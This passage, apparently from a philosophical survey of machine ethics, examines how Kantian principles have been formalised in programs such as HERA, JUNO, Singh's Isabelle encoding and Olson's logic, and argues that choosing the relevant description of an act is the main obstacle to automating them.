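and the goal of pulling is that the first five survive. Under Reading 1, pulling is permissible. The death of person 6 doesn't cause anyone's survival, because the five would live even if person 6 somehow escaped, and so the agent isn't using her. Under Reading 2, she counts as a means simply because pulling causes her death. She gains nothing from the goal, so pulling is impermissible. Refraining is permissible under both, as the earlier conference version of the paper points out.

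Reading 1 gives this result only because the model attaches the harm to person 6's death. In the false-promise model, Lindner and Bentzen attach part of the harm to the action itself, by marking the borrowing as bad for Alice. If a modeller marked pulling the lever as bad for person 6 in the same way, the pull would affect her and cause the five to be rescued. She would then be a means under Reading 1, and pulling would be impermissible. Both ways of entering the harm are natural, and the definitions don't determine which to use.

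But-for causation creates a related problem, which Lindner and Bentzen illustrate with an agent who shoots someone already about to die of poison. The victim would have died without the shot, so the shot isn't a but-for cause of the death. They set the problem aside because their examples don't need a better definition of cause.

One of the dilemmas from 2017 does need one. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save the other three people on board by throwing the biggest man into the sea. He would drown either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. If the modeller adds persons to this model and marks only the death as bad for him, he isn't a means under either reading, and the humanity principle permits throwing him in. But the crew would be throwing him in to get rid of his weight, and it is hard to think of a clearer case of using a person. Marking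 the throwing itself as bad for him would correct the verdict.

### What makes the check easy

Olson's search for a contradiction may never end, but HERA always gives an answer because the modeller supplies a finite list of true-or-false variables and an equation for every consequence. In a model with twenty variables, the program finds all the causes by switching each variable once and recomputing the others, which takes almost no time. It then looks up the goals and the plus and minus signs.

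HERA is this quick because the modeller has already settled the difficult questions of which consequences to mention, what causes what, who counts as a patient, what the agent is aiming at, and what is good or bad for whom. The program also treats the model as complete, so if the modeller forgets to record that borrowing the money and keeping it are bad for Alice, the false promise passes. Singh's and Olson's programs need general premises about lenders, which a programmer can reuse for other borrowers, but a causal agency model describes only one situation.

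In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) considers HERA more flexible than other attempts because it can model several ethical theories at once. But he objects that a human has to build the causal models in advance, and that the agent can't revise them when it gets new information or enters a new environment.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge the same limitation and reduce it slightly. They let the robot spread its belief over several models and update it as it watches people. In their example, the robot doesn't know whether killing three people is good or bad, or whether baking a cake is. It starts with four models, one for each combination, each with a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people praise good things with a probability of 0.8 and bad things with a probability of 0.2, and the reverse for criticism. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn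 a death, the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad has a probability of 0.64.

One could use the same method for the plus and minus signs in a Kantian model. The robot would still choose among models that a person wrote, all with the same equations and goals. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work.

### Giving reasons

A verdict of "False" doesn't tell Bob what is wrong with his plan. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, extend HERA so that it can explain itself. They distinguish three kinds of reason:

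- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict by itself.
- A necessary reason is a smallest condition without which the verdict would have been different.
- A necessary part of a sufficient reason is a necessary reason that is contained in a sufficient one.

Lindner and Möllney use a trolley case with one person on each track and a principle that forbids causing any bad consequence. Pulling the lever is impermissible, and the sufficient reason is that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each of these two facts is also a necessary reason, because the verdict would change without it. Each is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient reason, a kind of explanation they find short and to the point.

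Such reasons don't always exist. If pulling the lever killed two people, either death would be sufficient to forbid it, so neither would be necessary. The program would then have to give a longer explanation.

Lindner and Möllney demonstrate the method on two other principles, not the Kantian one, but its result for the flowers is easy to work out. Giving them is impermissible because they make Alice happy, her happiness makes Celia happy, Celia's happiness is Bob's goal, and no goal of his benefits Alice. The last condition is also necessary for the verdict, so HERA could tell Bob that he would have been allowed to give the flowers if Alice's happiness had been one of his goals. A sincere user might learn something from that explanation, but it would also show someone who only wants permission what to add to the file.

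Explaining a verdict takes much more computation than reaching it. The program reaches a verdict by evaluating the formula once, but to explain the verdict it must check whether the formula's truth value would change if the facts were different. Finding even one sufficient reason is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, and the program looks for all of them. Under the principle of double effect, explaining why one may refrain from pulling the lever took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer.

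Lindner and Möllney also doubt that principles always supply the right kind of reason. They cite the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of visiting a friend in hospital, where "I visit you because visiting is not bad" is a poor thing to say. The Kantian principle does somewhat better, because its explanation would mention the friend's welfare as a goal of the visit.

### A smart home that changes its model

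A causal agency model describes one situation, so a robot that moves between situations needs more than one model. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) embeds HERA in an agent called JUNO, which changes its model as the context changes but keeps the same principle. JUNO starts from a default model, checks which contexts apply, and adjusts the goals, the background facts, and what is good or bad for whom. At night, for example, it adds that being awake is bad for the residents. It then passes the updated model to HERA and picks one of the permissible actions.

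Their case study is a smart home that Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues had sketched in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* in 2018. The house can turn on a games console to quiet noisy children when a parent wants to wrap Christmas presents or watch television. A utilitarian JUNO turns on the console in both cases. The Kantian JUNO does so only for the wrapping, because the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent watching television. The children enjoy the games in both cases, but as with Alice's flowers, that doesn't affect the Kantian JUNO's decision.

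Dennis and colleagues realized that users would struggle to state each action's goals. JUNO therefore has one list of goals for the whole system, and a consequence on the list counts as a goal of an action if the action causes it. This closes the loophole in which a borrower lists a repayment that will never happen.

It also loses the distinction the flowers case was meant to show. Suppose Bob cares about Alice's happiness in general but gives her these flowers only to please Celia. Alice's happiness is on his list and the flowers cause it, so JUNO's rule makes her happiness a goal of giving them, and the action passes regardless of his purpose on this occasion.

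The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening, it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house, and doesn't rank one above the other. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian principle to choose among the permitted actions.

They then use model checking a second time. HERA checks a formula in a single causal model, while a separate model checker goes through every possible combination and sequence of contexts to see how the agent would behave. This second checker proved that, under either principle, JUNO eventually tries to evacuate the house whenever it believes there is a fire. For the Kantian agent, the humanity principle alone can't explain this result, because it would also have permitted other actions during a fire.

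*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a version of JUNO that used the principle of double effect and failed to evacuate a house during a fire in the dark. The house had to turn on the lights so that people could see their way out. In the model, the lights had a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety had a value of 10. This made turning on the lights a bad means to a good end, so the principle ruled out the evacuation.

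This problem wouldn't have arisen under the humanity principle, because electricity isn't a person and nobody in the story is worse off with the lights on. Dennis and Fisher's point still applies to the principle, though. A system can be incorrect even after the people it affects have read and approved its model, although some developers think otherwise. Here each line of the model looked reasonable, and even its designers had missed what followed from it.

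They are inclined to repair it by making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the wasted electricity would be a side effect that plays no part in the escape. This repair resembles the choice between marking the lever and marking the death in the trolley case, because it reverses the verdict without changing what happens in the house.

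### After the first models

HERA judges one action at a time. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends this kind of judgement to whole plans and studies how hard it is to compute. Judging whole plans matters for a case like the false promise, in which the agent borrows money on one day and fails to repay it on another.

The library has also been used in teaching. The 2024 slides for the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* present versions in Python and Prolog, work through the flowers case, and include exercises in which students build the suicide and false promise cases themselves.

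In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen were investigating whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate in a social robot. The experiments summarized on Lindner's publications page, *Felix Lindner Publications*, which runs to 2020, address other questions. In his pilot study with Hanna Stellmach, 80 people watched a video of a robot that explained a moral dilemma and its decision, sounding either certain or uncertain. Those who didn't already know the dilemma seemed to blame the uncertain robot more for the same decision. This is some evidence against having a robot voice its doubts when its principles disagree, although a single pilot study can't settle the matter.

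Olson (2026) cites the formalization of the humanity principle, but Olson's logic doesn't use HERA's models. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) cites the JUNO paper.

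## How much does the verdict depend on the way the action is described?

Dennis and Fisher could reverse their smart home's verdict on an evacuation by describing the lights differently, without changing anything that happened in the house. The British philosopher Anscombe had already raised this kind of problem in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), where she called Kant's rule about universalizable maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as more than just a lie, for example as a lie told in certain circumstances. She made the same complaint about John Stuart Mill, who judged acts of murder and theft without noticing that people could describe them in other ways.

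*Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions* (O'Neill, 2004) illustrates the problem with an example from Anscombe's *Intention*. A man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people in a villa, and kills a group of war criminals. All five descriptions are true of the same movements. According to *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (Vaccarino Bremner, 2022), "I am moving my arm" can be universalized, but "I am fatally poisoning the inhabitants of this house" cannot.

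Neither sentence states a purpose, so neither is a maxim yet on Korsgaard's practical reading. But adding a purpose doesn't help much. "I will move my arm in order to kill the people in the villa" is a complete maxim, and the pump would work just as well if everyone with that purpose moved an arm.

Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, explains why this threatens the whole test. To apply it, you have to formulate a maxim that describes your act and circumstances. Many descriptions can be true, but some leave out morally relevant details and others include irrelevant ones. If one true description passes and another fails, the same act comes out both permissible and forbidden, unless there is a principled way to choose between them.

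Other ethical theories share Kant's problem. O'Neill thinks it affects every theory that judges acts under descriptions, including the Aristotelian kind that Anscombe found more promising. The philosopher David Lyons, whom Timmons quotes, exempts simple act utilitarianism because an act has the same consequences however it is described. That is true of the act itself, but a utilitarian program can use only the consequences that somebody has listed.

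### What each system takes as input

| System | What somebody enters | Who fills it in | What blocks a bad entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gensler's golden rule | An act by one person to another, with a complete description in general terms | The person who is testing herself | The description must name nobody and leave nothing out |
| Singh | A circumstance, an act and a goal | Whoever writes the maxim in Isabelle | The circumstance must not contain the act or the goal |
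| Olson | An act for a purpose | Whoever writes the formula | There is no slot for circumstances, and variables replace names |
| Hooker and Kim | Reasons that the agent takes to justify an act | A person who works out the agent's plan | The reasons must be jointly sufficient, each must be necessary, and the plan must be as general as the agent's own reasoning |
| HERA | Variables, equations, goals, and who is better or worse off | The modeller | The equations must not be circular |

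A machine can check some of these conditions, such as whether HERA's equations are circular, but an entry can satisfy them and still leave out the one fact that matters. Hooker and Kim's conditions go further, but to apply them somebody has to find out what the agent would do if one of her reasons were missing.

### Karli's act under four descriptions

Suppose Karli tells Jan, "Lend me the money and I'll pay you back next month", but doesn't intend to repay it. We can truthfully describe her action as making a false promise, uttering sounds, or borrowing from a friend. We can also describe it as a false promise made by somebody with exactly her full name, which picks out only Karli if nobody else shares that name.

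The results below come from working through the definitions by hand. The results in Gensler's column hold if Karli is unwilling to be cheated and answers the program's question exactly as worded. Singh's column is based on her printed definitions with the repairs they need. The results in HERA's column hold if the modeller changes only the name of the action.

| Description | Gensler | Singh, repaired | Olson | HERA |
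|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false promise to repay | violation | prohibited | impermissible | impermissible |
| Uttering sounds | no violation | passes | no contradiction | impermissible |
| A false promise by someone with Karli's full name | violation | passes | impermissible | impermissible |
| Borrowing from a friend | no violation | passes | no contradiction | impermissible |

If a false promise is described only as uttering sounds, the universal law in Olson's logic becomes that everyone who wants money to travel utters sounds to somebody. The proof then fails at the step where people stop believing promises, because the background fact about trust concerns false promises, which the law no longer mentions.

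A programmer could try to restore the proof by adding that Karli makes Jan a false promise by uttering these sounds, and that the sounds bring in money only if Jan believes her. Under Olson's original premise, a single lie destroys all trust, so the contradiction returns, but it follows from Karli's lie alone, without the universal law. Under the more realistic premise that lenders trust borrowers as long as most are honest, the contradiction doesn't return, because the other borrowers in the universalized world merely utter sounds, which honest borrowers do too.

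Singh's test fails for a similar reason. Her premise about trust covers only falsehoods, and an utterance need not be false. In some possible world, everyone who is short of money asks honestly and Karli gets her loan, so the maxim passes.

Anscombe gives a reason to doubt that a general rule could turn the sounds into a promise. Suppose I order potatoes from a grocer, he delivers them, and he sends me a bill. She calls these facts "brute relative to" the description that I owe him money. In normal circumstances they justify saying that I owe it, but they don't entail it, because something exceptional may be going on. She thinks nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, since one can always imagine a further context that changes what the other facts mean. Karli's sounds amount to a promise in an ordinary conversation, but not if she and Jan are rehearsing a play. With a default rule,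 a programmer could add the rehearsal as an exception when it comes up, but still wouldn't know which exceptions are missing.

Including Karli's name in the description changes only Singh's verdict. In Singh's formalization, the name is part of the circumstance, so only one person lies in the universalized world, lenders go on trusting people, and Karli gets her money. The condition on well-formed maxims doesn't exclude this maxim, because having a certain name involves neither lying nor getting money.

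Singh's definition of universal willing, as printed, would have prevented this. Its circumstance has no variable for a person, so Karli's name stays a fact about Karli, and in the universalized world everybody lies as long as *she* has that name. Tailoring by name becomes possible only once somebody repairs the definition so that each person acts on their own circumstances, as Kant's test requires.

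The golden rule test also works when the description includes a name, but for a different reason. When Karli reverses the roles, she has to give Jan all of her own relevant properties, so she imagines a Jan who is short of travel money and has her name. She is no more willing to let this person cheat her than anyone else. A narrow description weakens the universal law test because it reduces the number of people who act on the maxim, but the golden rule test only requires her to imagine one such person.

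"Borrowing from a friend" passes the universal law tests too easily. Borrowing money includes receiving it, so Karli has the money in any world where she borrows, however many others do the same. "Asking a friend for a loan" passes too, since everyone can ask.

Karli can also answer Gensler's question without lying, because she is willing for Jan to borrow from her. As O'Neill points out, we consent to what other people do under some descriptions and not under others. Gensler asks for a complete description, which would include the plan not to repay, but a program that displays only the word "borrow" can't enforce this requirement.

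HERA's verdict can still depend on how the modeller thinks of the act, even though renaming the action changes nothing else in the model. A modeller who thinks of it as a loan between friends may not enter a minus sign for Jan, and then the act is permissible.

Hooker and Kim's conditions would exclude Karli's name from the description of her action, because she would tell the same lie under any other name, but they don't clearly exclude describing the lie as uttering sounds. If she would say whatever got her the money, then "I can get the money by uttering sounds" is a sufficient reason for uttering them, and everybody could act on that reason successfully.

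### What can be wrong with a description

Singh's example of an overly narrow description is "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money." She considers answering that a name is morally irrelevant, but sees that this would require a definition of relevance.

Henry Allison is less worried in his 2011 commentary on the *Groundwork*. According to a course page from Pomona College, he replies that maxims are general policies and nobody really has one about a particular person on a particular date. The page expresses some doubt about this reply and mentions a student's observation that people often tell themselves "just this once" when they do something wrong. The student has a point, because if Karli sincerely resolves to lie once, to Jan, this April, her description is both narrow and honest. Allison could say that she isn't acting on a maxim at all, but then Kant's test gives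 no verdict on her lie.

The opposite error is to describe the act too broadly. Olson observes that when Karli murders Jan, she also "destroys a collection of cells", and that her maxim might pass under this description. Under the definitions, it does pass. The cells are mentioned only in the act, so the law is that everyone who wants to be securely hired over a rival destroys some collection of cells. Karli's rivals can comply by boiling a carrot, so it no longer follows that anyone murders her, and there is no contradiction.

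A broad description can also condemn an innocent act. Jonathan Dancy, a philosopher who doubts that morality consists of general principles, gives a sequence that Vaccarino Bremner repeats:

1. You are causing someone pain, so you are doing something wrong.
2. The pain is a lawful punishment for a recognized offence, so you are not doing something wrong.
3. The court convicted this person unjustly, so you are doing something wrong after all.

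Each line adds a true fact and reverses the verdict. A programmer who stops after the second line assumes that no further fact would change the verdict, but she cannot check that assumption from the first two lines alone.

Oedipus killed a stranger who was in fact his father and married a widow who was in fact his mother. Olson mentions the story to show that descriptions matter, but it differs from the case of the cells. Karli knows that she is killing a person and could have said so. Oedipus didn't know that he was marrying his mother, so "I will marry my mother" was not his maxim, even though it describes what he did.

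Olson's logic can get this wrong, because it has a rule that an agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. If one of the background facts is that the queen of Thebes is Oedipus's mother, the logic implies that he wills to marry his mother when he wills to marry the queen. Olson assumes that the agent knows the background facts, so the programmer should leave out this one, which Oedipus doesn't know. But leaving out whatever the agent doesn't know makes ignorance an excuse in every case. If Karli has never bothered to learn that lenders lose trust when people cheat them, the programmer has to leave that fact out too, and her false promise passes the test.

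Some maxims fail even though the action is innocent and accurately described. Pomona College's page gives two of Allison's examples: playing tennis at ten on Sunday because the courts will be empty, and buying clockwork trains but never selling them. If everyone played at ten, the courts would be full, and if nobody sold trains, a collector could hardly buy any. Allison again replies that these are not general enough to be maxims. That may be right about the tennis example, but "I buy clockwork trains and never sell them" is as general as most collectors' policies.

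As with the quiet beach, the usual fix is to change the description, here to "I play when the courts are empty." But Karli can do the same, changing her maxim to "When I am short of travel money and the lender would believe me, I make a false promise to get it." This maxim passes under Singh's repaired definitions because there is a possible world in which Jan is the only lender who would believe anyone. In that world, Karli lies to Jan and gets the money, and everybody else complies with the maxim by doing nothing. The maxim is also well-formed, because Jan might be ready to believe Karli on a day when Karli stays silent.

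Karli cheats Jan, while the tennis player cheats nobody, but the wording of the two maxims doesn't show this difference. Both plans depend on other people not doing the same. If a programmer allows the change for tennis and refuses it for lying, she is relying on something other than the universal law test.

Singh has another example of a harmless maxim. Its circumstance is "When I am a man", its act is to marry a man, and its goal is to spend one's life with him. Critics say it fails because reproduction would stop if all men married men. But all men could act on the maxim together, unlike in the crowded courts example. The end of reproduction also wouldn't obviously defeat the maxim's goal, which is to spend a life with someone who already exists.

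But Singh's treatment of the mother who kills her crying baby makes that defence harder to use. Singh applies the mother's maxim to the past and argues that the mother's own mother might have killed her. If the universalized world includes the past, the man who wants to marry might never have been born, and his maxim fails for the same reason as the mother's.

Kantians answer that the circumstance should be that he loves the other man, not that he is a man himself. Everyone can act on that version. Singh notes that choosing this wording requires knowing that people generally marry for love. One can also check the wording, without first assuming that the marriage is permissible, by asking whether he would marry a man he didn't love. He would not, so being a man was never his whole reason.

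### Remedies that don't go far enough

The simplest remedy is to ban names from maxims. Timmons reports the idea that an act can't be right or wrong just because a particular person did it, but says that such formal restrictions don't go very far. A description without names can still pick out exactly one person. Karli can replace her name with the hour and place of her birth, and her maxim will be as narrow as before.

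In Olson's logic, the effect of removing names also depends on notation. Olson writes Karli's purpose as

HasTravelMoney(karli)

but could just as well have written

HasMoneyFor(karli, travel)

The two formulas mean the same thing, but in the second, "travel" is a constant, and the transformation replaces every constant in the purpose with a variable. The law then becomes that everyone who wants money for any purpose makes a false promise. In the earlier case of a hundred borrowers, ten of them travellers, all hundred have to lie under the second formula, compared with only the ten travellers under the first.

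Olson's main protection against tailoring is to leave circumstances out of maxims. Karli can still tailor the purpose, for example by refusing to help others in order to compose a symphony. Leaving out circumstances can also forbid innocent actions. Suppose Ben wants to marry Leo in order to spend his life with him. Both men appear in the purpose, so the law is that whoever wants to spend a life with someone marries that person. Anna also wants to spend her life with Leo, so in the universalized world she and Ben both marry him. If the background facts limit everyone to one spouse, this is a contradiction, and Ben may not marry Leo. Adding "if he will have me" to the maxim would solve the problem, but that is a circumstance, which Olson leaves out.

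Timmons explains that O'Neill proposed a different remedy in 1975, which is to test the action under the description on which the agent acts. Kant's test applies to a maxim, and the agent's maxim already contains a description, so the test doesn't need a separate rule for choosing the relevant one. Karli chose her words because Jan will take them as a promise, so her maxim describes the action as making a promise rather than uttering sounds.

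This deals well with descriptions that someone invents afterwards to get a better verdict. But O'Neill accepted that people form maxims in ignorance, with biases, and while deceiving themselves, so the test can show only that an agent has decided rightly given how she understands her situation, not that the act is right. Suppose Karli has convinced herself that she is borrowing and that the money to repay Jan will turn up somehow. Her sincere maxim is to borrow from a friend, so it passes, even though Jan never gets her money back.

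O'Neill also suggested that agents should check their maxims for ignorance and bias. Timmons doubts that O'Neill can say this without a theory of relevance. When Karli speaks to Jan, she doesn't know which nerves move her tongue, and nobody thinks she should find out first. She only needs to correct ignorance that is morally relevant, but this check was supposed to make it unnecessary to say which ignorance is relevant.

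Barbara Herman argues that agents must understand their actions in moral terms before they can use Kant's principle, and she proposes that "rules of moral salience" give them this understanding. As O'Neill quotes her, people typically learn these rules while growing up in a society. The rules alert them to "moral danger" and may indicate which actions need a justification, but they don't generate duties. Karli's upbringing would make her notice that she is about to deceive a friend, and she would then use Kant's test to determine whether she may.

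O'Neill asks what shows that the rules a person has learned pick out the really relevant descriptions, and how much Kant's principle still contributes once someone has such rules. Vaccarino Bremner also objects that the rules depend on culture and education and have little basis in Kant's own text. Her contrast between bullying and teasing provides a good test case. A boy who grew up where everyone counts mocking a stammer as teasing may have rules that don't mark it as cruel, so he enters "I will tease a classmate to make the others laugh". Herman's account explains why he missed the cruelty, but it gives the program no way to correct him.

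Timmons tries to give the rules a firmer basis by deriving them from the humanity principle. Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* contains a system of duties to oneself and others, with terms such as lying, servility, ingratitude and malice. Timmons reads these as a partial list of what is always morally relevant, because such acts damage or neglect people's capacity to set their own ends. A maxim should include all the morally relevant features of the act and the circumstances, and no others. This requirement handles several hard cases. Karli's maxim must include the lie and leave out her name, and the tennis player's must leave out ten o'clock on Sunday.

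The list isn't complete, and Timmons doesn't claim it is. He cites Kant's question of whether a person should economize on food, and whether in old age or already in youth. Age matters there, though in many other decisions it doesn't. A program that checked maxims only for terms like "lying" and "malice" would miss the case of an old man starving himself to save money. Timmons also accepts that a lie always counts against an act but may not settle the matter, so a complicated case might require testing a series of maxims, which somebody would have to choose.

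It is also doubtful that such a list could be fully independent of moral judgement. R. M. Hare, whom Timmons quotes with approval, held that anyone who decides which features of a situation are morally relevant is "already in the moral business". Calling the lie relevant means saying that it is a reason for or against the act. If Hare is right, a programmer who requires every maxim to mention lies has put a moral judgement into the software before the test begins.

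A program that tests every true description of an action gets conflicting results, so it still needs a rule for combining them. If an action is permissible whenever one description passes, Karli may cheat Jan, because "uttering sounds" passes. If a single failure rules an action out, almost nothing is permissible. Suppose Karli decides to repay Jan and goes to the bank at ten because there is no queue then. If everyone who wanted to avoid the queue went at ten, there would be one, so her trip fails the test. Keeping the money also fails, so she has no permissible option.

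Counting the descriptions that pass and those that fail doesn't help either, since anyone can invent more of either kind. Using only the most complete description also fails, because it fits nobody but Karli. The universalized world would then be the same as the actual one, and every lie that works would pass.

### Agents who already see what matters

Defenders of Kant can reply that the test is meant for people who already have some moral understanding. In Herman's view, a moral agent has learned to see situations in terms of what matters morally, and brings this understanding to the test. Kant himself had great confidence in ordinary people. In a passage of the *Groundwork* that Timmons quotes, he writes that human reason, "with this compass in hand", can tell right from wrong without being taught anything new. The borrower in Kant's example knows that he is about to make a false promise.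 He is tempted to make an exception for himself, and the test is well suited to that temptation.

O'Neill connects the problem to a distinction in Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. In determinant judgement you already have a concept and decide whether a thing falls under it, as when you see a bird and check whether it is a chaffinch. In reflective judgement you have only the bird and try to work out what sort it is. The universal-law programs do neither, because by the time Isabelle receives Karli's maxim, a person has both thought of the concept "false promise" and decided that it applies.

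In later work, which Vaccarino Bremner discusses, O'Neill argues that people who worry about relevant descriptions think like spectators. A spectator can describe an existing act in many ways, but someone deciding what to do has not acted yet and must choose which description to make true. O'Neill says that noticing that a child is being bullied is ethically very important, but that one still has to decide whether to intervene.

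Vaccarino Bremner answers that noticing and deciding are not so separate. If you see the scene as bullying, you already have a reason to step in, and if you see it as teasing, you may laugh it off. The same seems true of Karli. She decides before she acts, but her decision depends on whether she sees Jan as someone who trusts her or as a convenient source of cash. Vaccarino Bremner proposes that people use reflective judgement to form their maxims, and to revise them when they discover an important feature of a case that they had overlooked. She presents this as a power of human judgement rather than an algorithm.

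The Kantian reply is a reasonable defence of Kant, but it leaves a considerable problem for machines, because Isabelle has had no upbringing to teach it to be alert to deceiving a friend. Olson is drawn to the universal law test partly because it works without a list of moral intuitions, but admits that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgement. Olson says the logic reduces how much of these humans must supply, but may not remove the need for them.

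The test may still be useful once the description is right. A person can know that she is about to tell a lie and be unsure whether this particular lie is excusable, as many people are about lying to the murderer at the door. Herman's rules would only alert her to the lie, so a program that worked out what follows if everyone in her position told it could help her. But the program can't check whether she has described her position well. If Karli enters "borrow from a friend", she gets the same result as an honest borrower who enters the same words.

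## Is the description the real bottleneck, and can machines supply it?

A program that gives Karli and an honest borrower the same result has an obvious weakness in its input, but the input may not be the hardest part to fix. The reasoning can take too long or never finish, and the program also needs background facts about how people behave. Would a faster machine or more data remove any of these obstacles?

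### Computation

In the philosophy doctoral thesis *How to build nice robots* (Lund University, 2025), Stenseke concludes that nearly all the problems that ethical theories set for a decision-maker are intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If the steps double with every added item, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

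Stenseke's earlier paper *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) collects results on the kinds of logic that machine ethicists use:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Check a formula of basic modal logic in a given model | Linear: the time grows in proportion to the input |
| Decide whether such a formula holds in every model | PSPACE-complete: a modest amount of memory is enough, but every known method can take exponential time |
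| The same, for several agents and with an operator for common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) | EXPTIME-complete: exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case |
| Decide whether a formula can be true in a fragment of STIT, a logic of what agents "see to" | Undecidable |
| Draw conclusions in one defeasible deontic logic, a rule-based logic that allows exceptions | Tractable |

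A full model of the universalized world might need common knowledge, because lenders there know how borrowers behave, borrowers know that lenders know it, and so on. But the program could probably stop at the second level of beliefs about beliefs, since Stenseke reports that going further brings no significant advantage in strategic games. Korsgaard's murderer example is at the second level, because the murderer doesn't believe that you believe he is a murderer.

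The tractable logic achieves its speed by leaving out quantifiers. It can't express "everyone who wants travel money lies", so a programmer would have to write out the law for each person by name. This is clumsy but possible with a finite list of borrowers.

These results have mattered little in practice so far because the published examples are tiny. Olson's proofs, for instance, need only two or three background facts each. The results also describe the worst case, and *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* notes that engineers still use dynamic logic to verify programs, although deciding whether its formulas can be true is EXPTIME-complete. Computation would become a serious obstacle for a robot that had to test every maxim against a large store of facts. Faster machines would delay that obstacle slightly but would not solve undecidability, which a designer can avoid only by choosing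 a weaker language or a finite domain.

### Background facts

A faster machine doesn't provide any more information about lenders. More data would help only up to a point, because the surveys that Hooker and Kim propose can't measure what happens in the universalized world.

Lenders also differ. Stenseke thinks that rules containing their own justification, such as the categorical imperative and some versions of the golden rule, are hard to apply when people vary in what they expect, what they want and how well they reason. Such rules would work if everyone were alike, whether in Kant's ideal "kingdom of ends" or in a Hobbesian war of all against all. A bank would stop lending to travellers as soon as defaults rose, but Jan might still lend to Karli because they are friends. "People stop believing such promises" therefore summarizes many different reactions, and the verdict on Karli could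 depend on whom she asks for the loan.

A language model could supply some of these facts on demand. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), which isn't about ethics, describes a logical reasoner that puts each atomic statement into words and prompts a language model twice, once to verify it and once to refute it. For example, the model might both verify and refute "Jan believes Karli's promise", which would indicate conflicting evidence, or do neither, which would indicate a lack of information. Because a language model's answers can change, the reasoner stores the first pair and reuses it.

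To use this for Kant's test, a programmer would have to label each statement with the world it describes. Jan believes Karli in the actual world and doubts her in the universalized one. If the store has only one entry for "Jan believes Karli's promise", the program carries the answer from one world into the other and the contradiction disappears. With these labels, the stored answers would be stable, including any that were wrong from the start.

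Another missing fact is how many people would act on the maxim. The formal versions of Kant's test assume that everyone with the maxim's purpose does so. In *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020), the psychologists Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model how ordinary people ask "What if everybody did that?" Their model replaces "everybody" with the number of people who would want to do it. In their main example, somebody on a lake wants to use a new, more powerful fishing hook. One such hook does no harm, but many would wipe out the fish. Participants found it less acceptable for him to use it when more people were interested in doing so.

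This works well for the tennis player from Allison's commentary. If hardly anyone else wants to play at ten on Sunday, the courts stay empty and he does nothing wrong. It works less well for Karli, because in a town of honest people she may be the only one who wants to lie. If so, the estimate is one liar, lending survives, and her plan passes. Kant's test assumes that everyone in the town lies in order to catch exceptions like hers. The model also predicts people's moral judgments, not whether those judgments are correct. And its criterion is whether things go badly for the group, whereas a practical contradiction depends on whether the agent's own purpose fails.

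### The description

How many people want to do something depends on how someone describes it. Many want to catch more fish, fewer want this particular hook, and perhaps only one wants to use it at the north end of the lake on his birthday.

The background facts a programmer thinks to include also depend on how she describes the act. If she enters "false promise", she can see that she needs a premise about trust, but she has no reason to look for one if she enters "borrowing from a friend". More computing power wouldn't correct this, since the prover would only process the same description faster. More data would show what people usually call such an act, but the usual name can be wrong, as when a whole school calls cruelty teasing.

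A bad description is also harder to detect than a false factual premise. One broken promise refutes Olson's premise that people believe promises only if nobody breaks them. "Karli is borrowing from a friend" is a bad description, but it is true, so no observation will refute it. This seems to me the best reason to call the description the real bottleneck.

The existing systems, though, went wrong in their formulas rather than in the description. Singh's printed axiom and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's premise about obligation did not mean what their authors intended. Those errors are embarrassing but fixable, and once they are fixed, the description is the next problem.

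### The input parser

Singh calls her code one component of a possible "ethics engine". An input parser would turn a real dilemma into a maxim, the Kantian test would judge it, and an output parser would turn the verdict into a prescription for action. She built only the test, and says translating real situations into logic is an open problem.

Her example is a drone that has to decide whether to bomb a weapons factory. Shrapnel would probably injure civilians in the hospital next door. The parser should produce a maxim whose circumstance is being at war, whose act is bombing a factory beside a hospital, and whose goal is ending the war quickly. She suggests finding such maxims with either machine learning or heuristics for "moral closeness", meaning how relevant a circumstance is to the act and goal.

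The suggested maxim mentions the hospital but leaves out the civilians, the drone's knowledge that they will probably be hurt, and the fact that the factory makes weapons. "I will destroy a weapons factory" and "I will do something likely to injure patients" would be equally true descriptions of the same act.

Adding the hospital to the maxim may not change the verdict. On the practical reading, the test is whether the bombing would still help end the war if everyone at war acted this way. That depends mostly on what the factories contribute to the war effort. The hospital matters only if hitting it prolongs the fighting, for example by provoking revenge. A parser could therefore identify exactly the feature that worries people without affecting the verdict. In HERA, one could at least record that the patients are worse off.

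### Language models as translators

When Singh published her system in 2022, an input parser was mostly hypothetical. Researchers now routinely ask language models to translate ordinary text into logic and then run a solver on the result. *DeonticBench* (2026), a set of test problems on reasoning with rules, includes a reference solution for every problem in the logic programming language Prolog. It also cites recent work in which adding a Prolog solver improved language models' reasoning about statutes.

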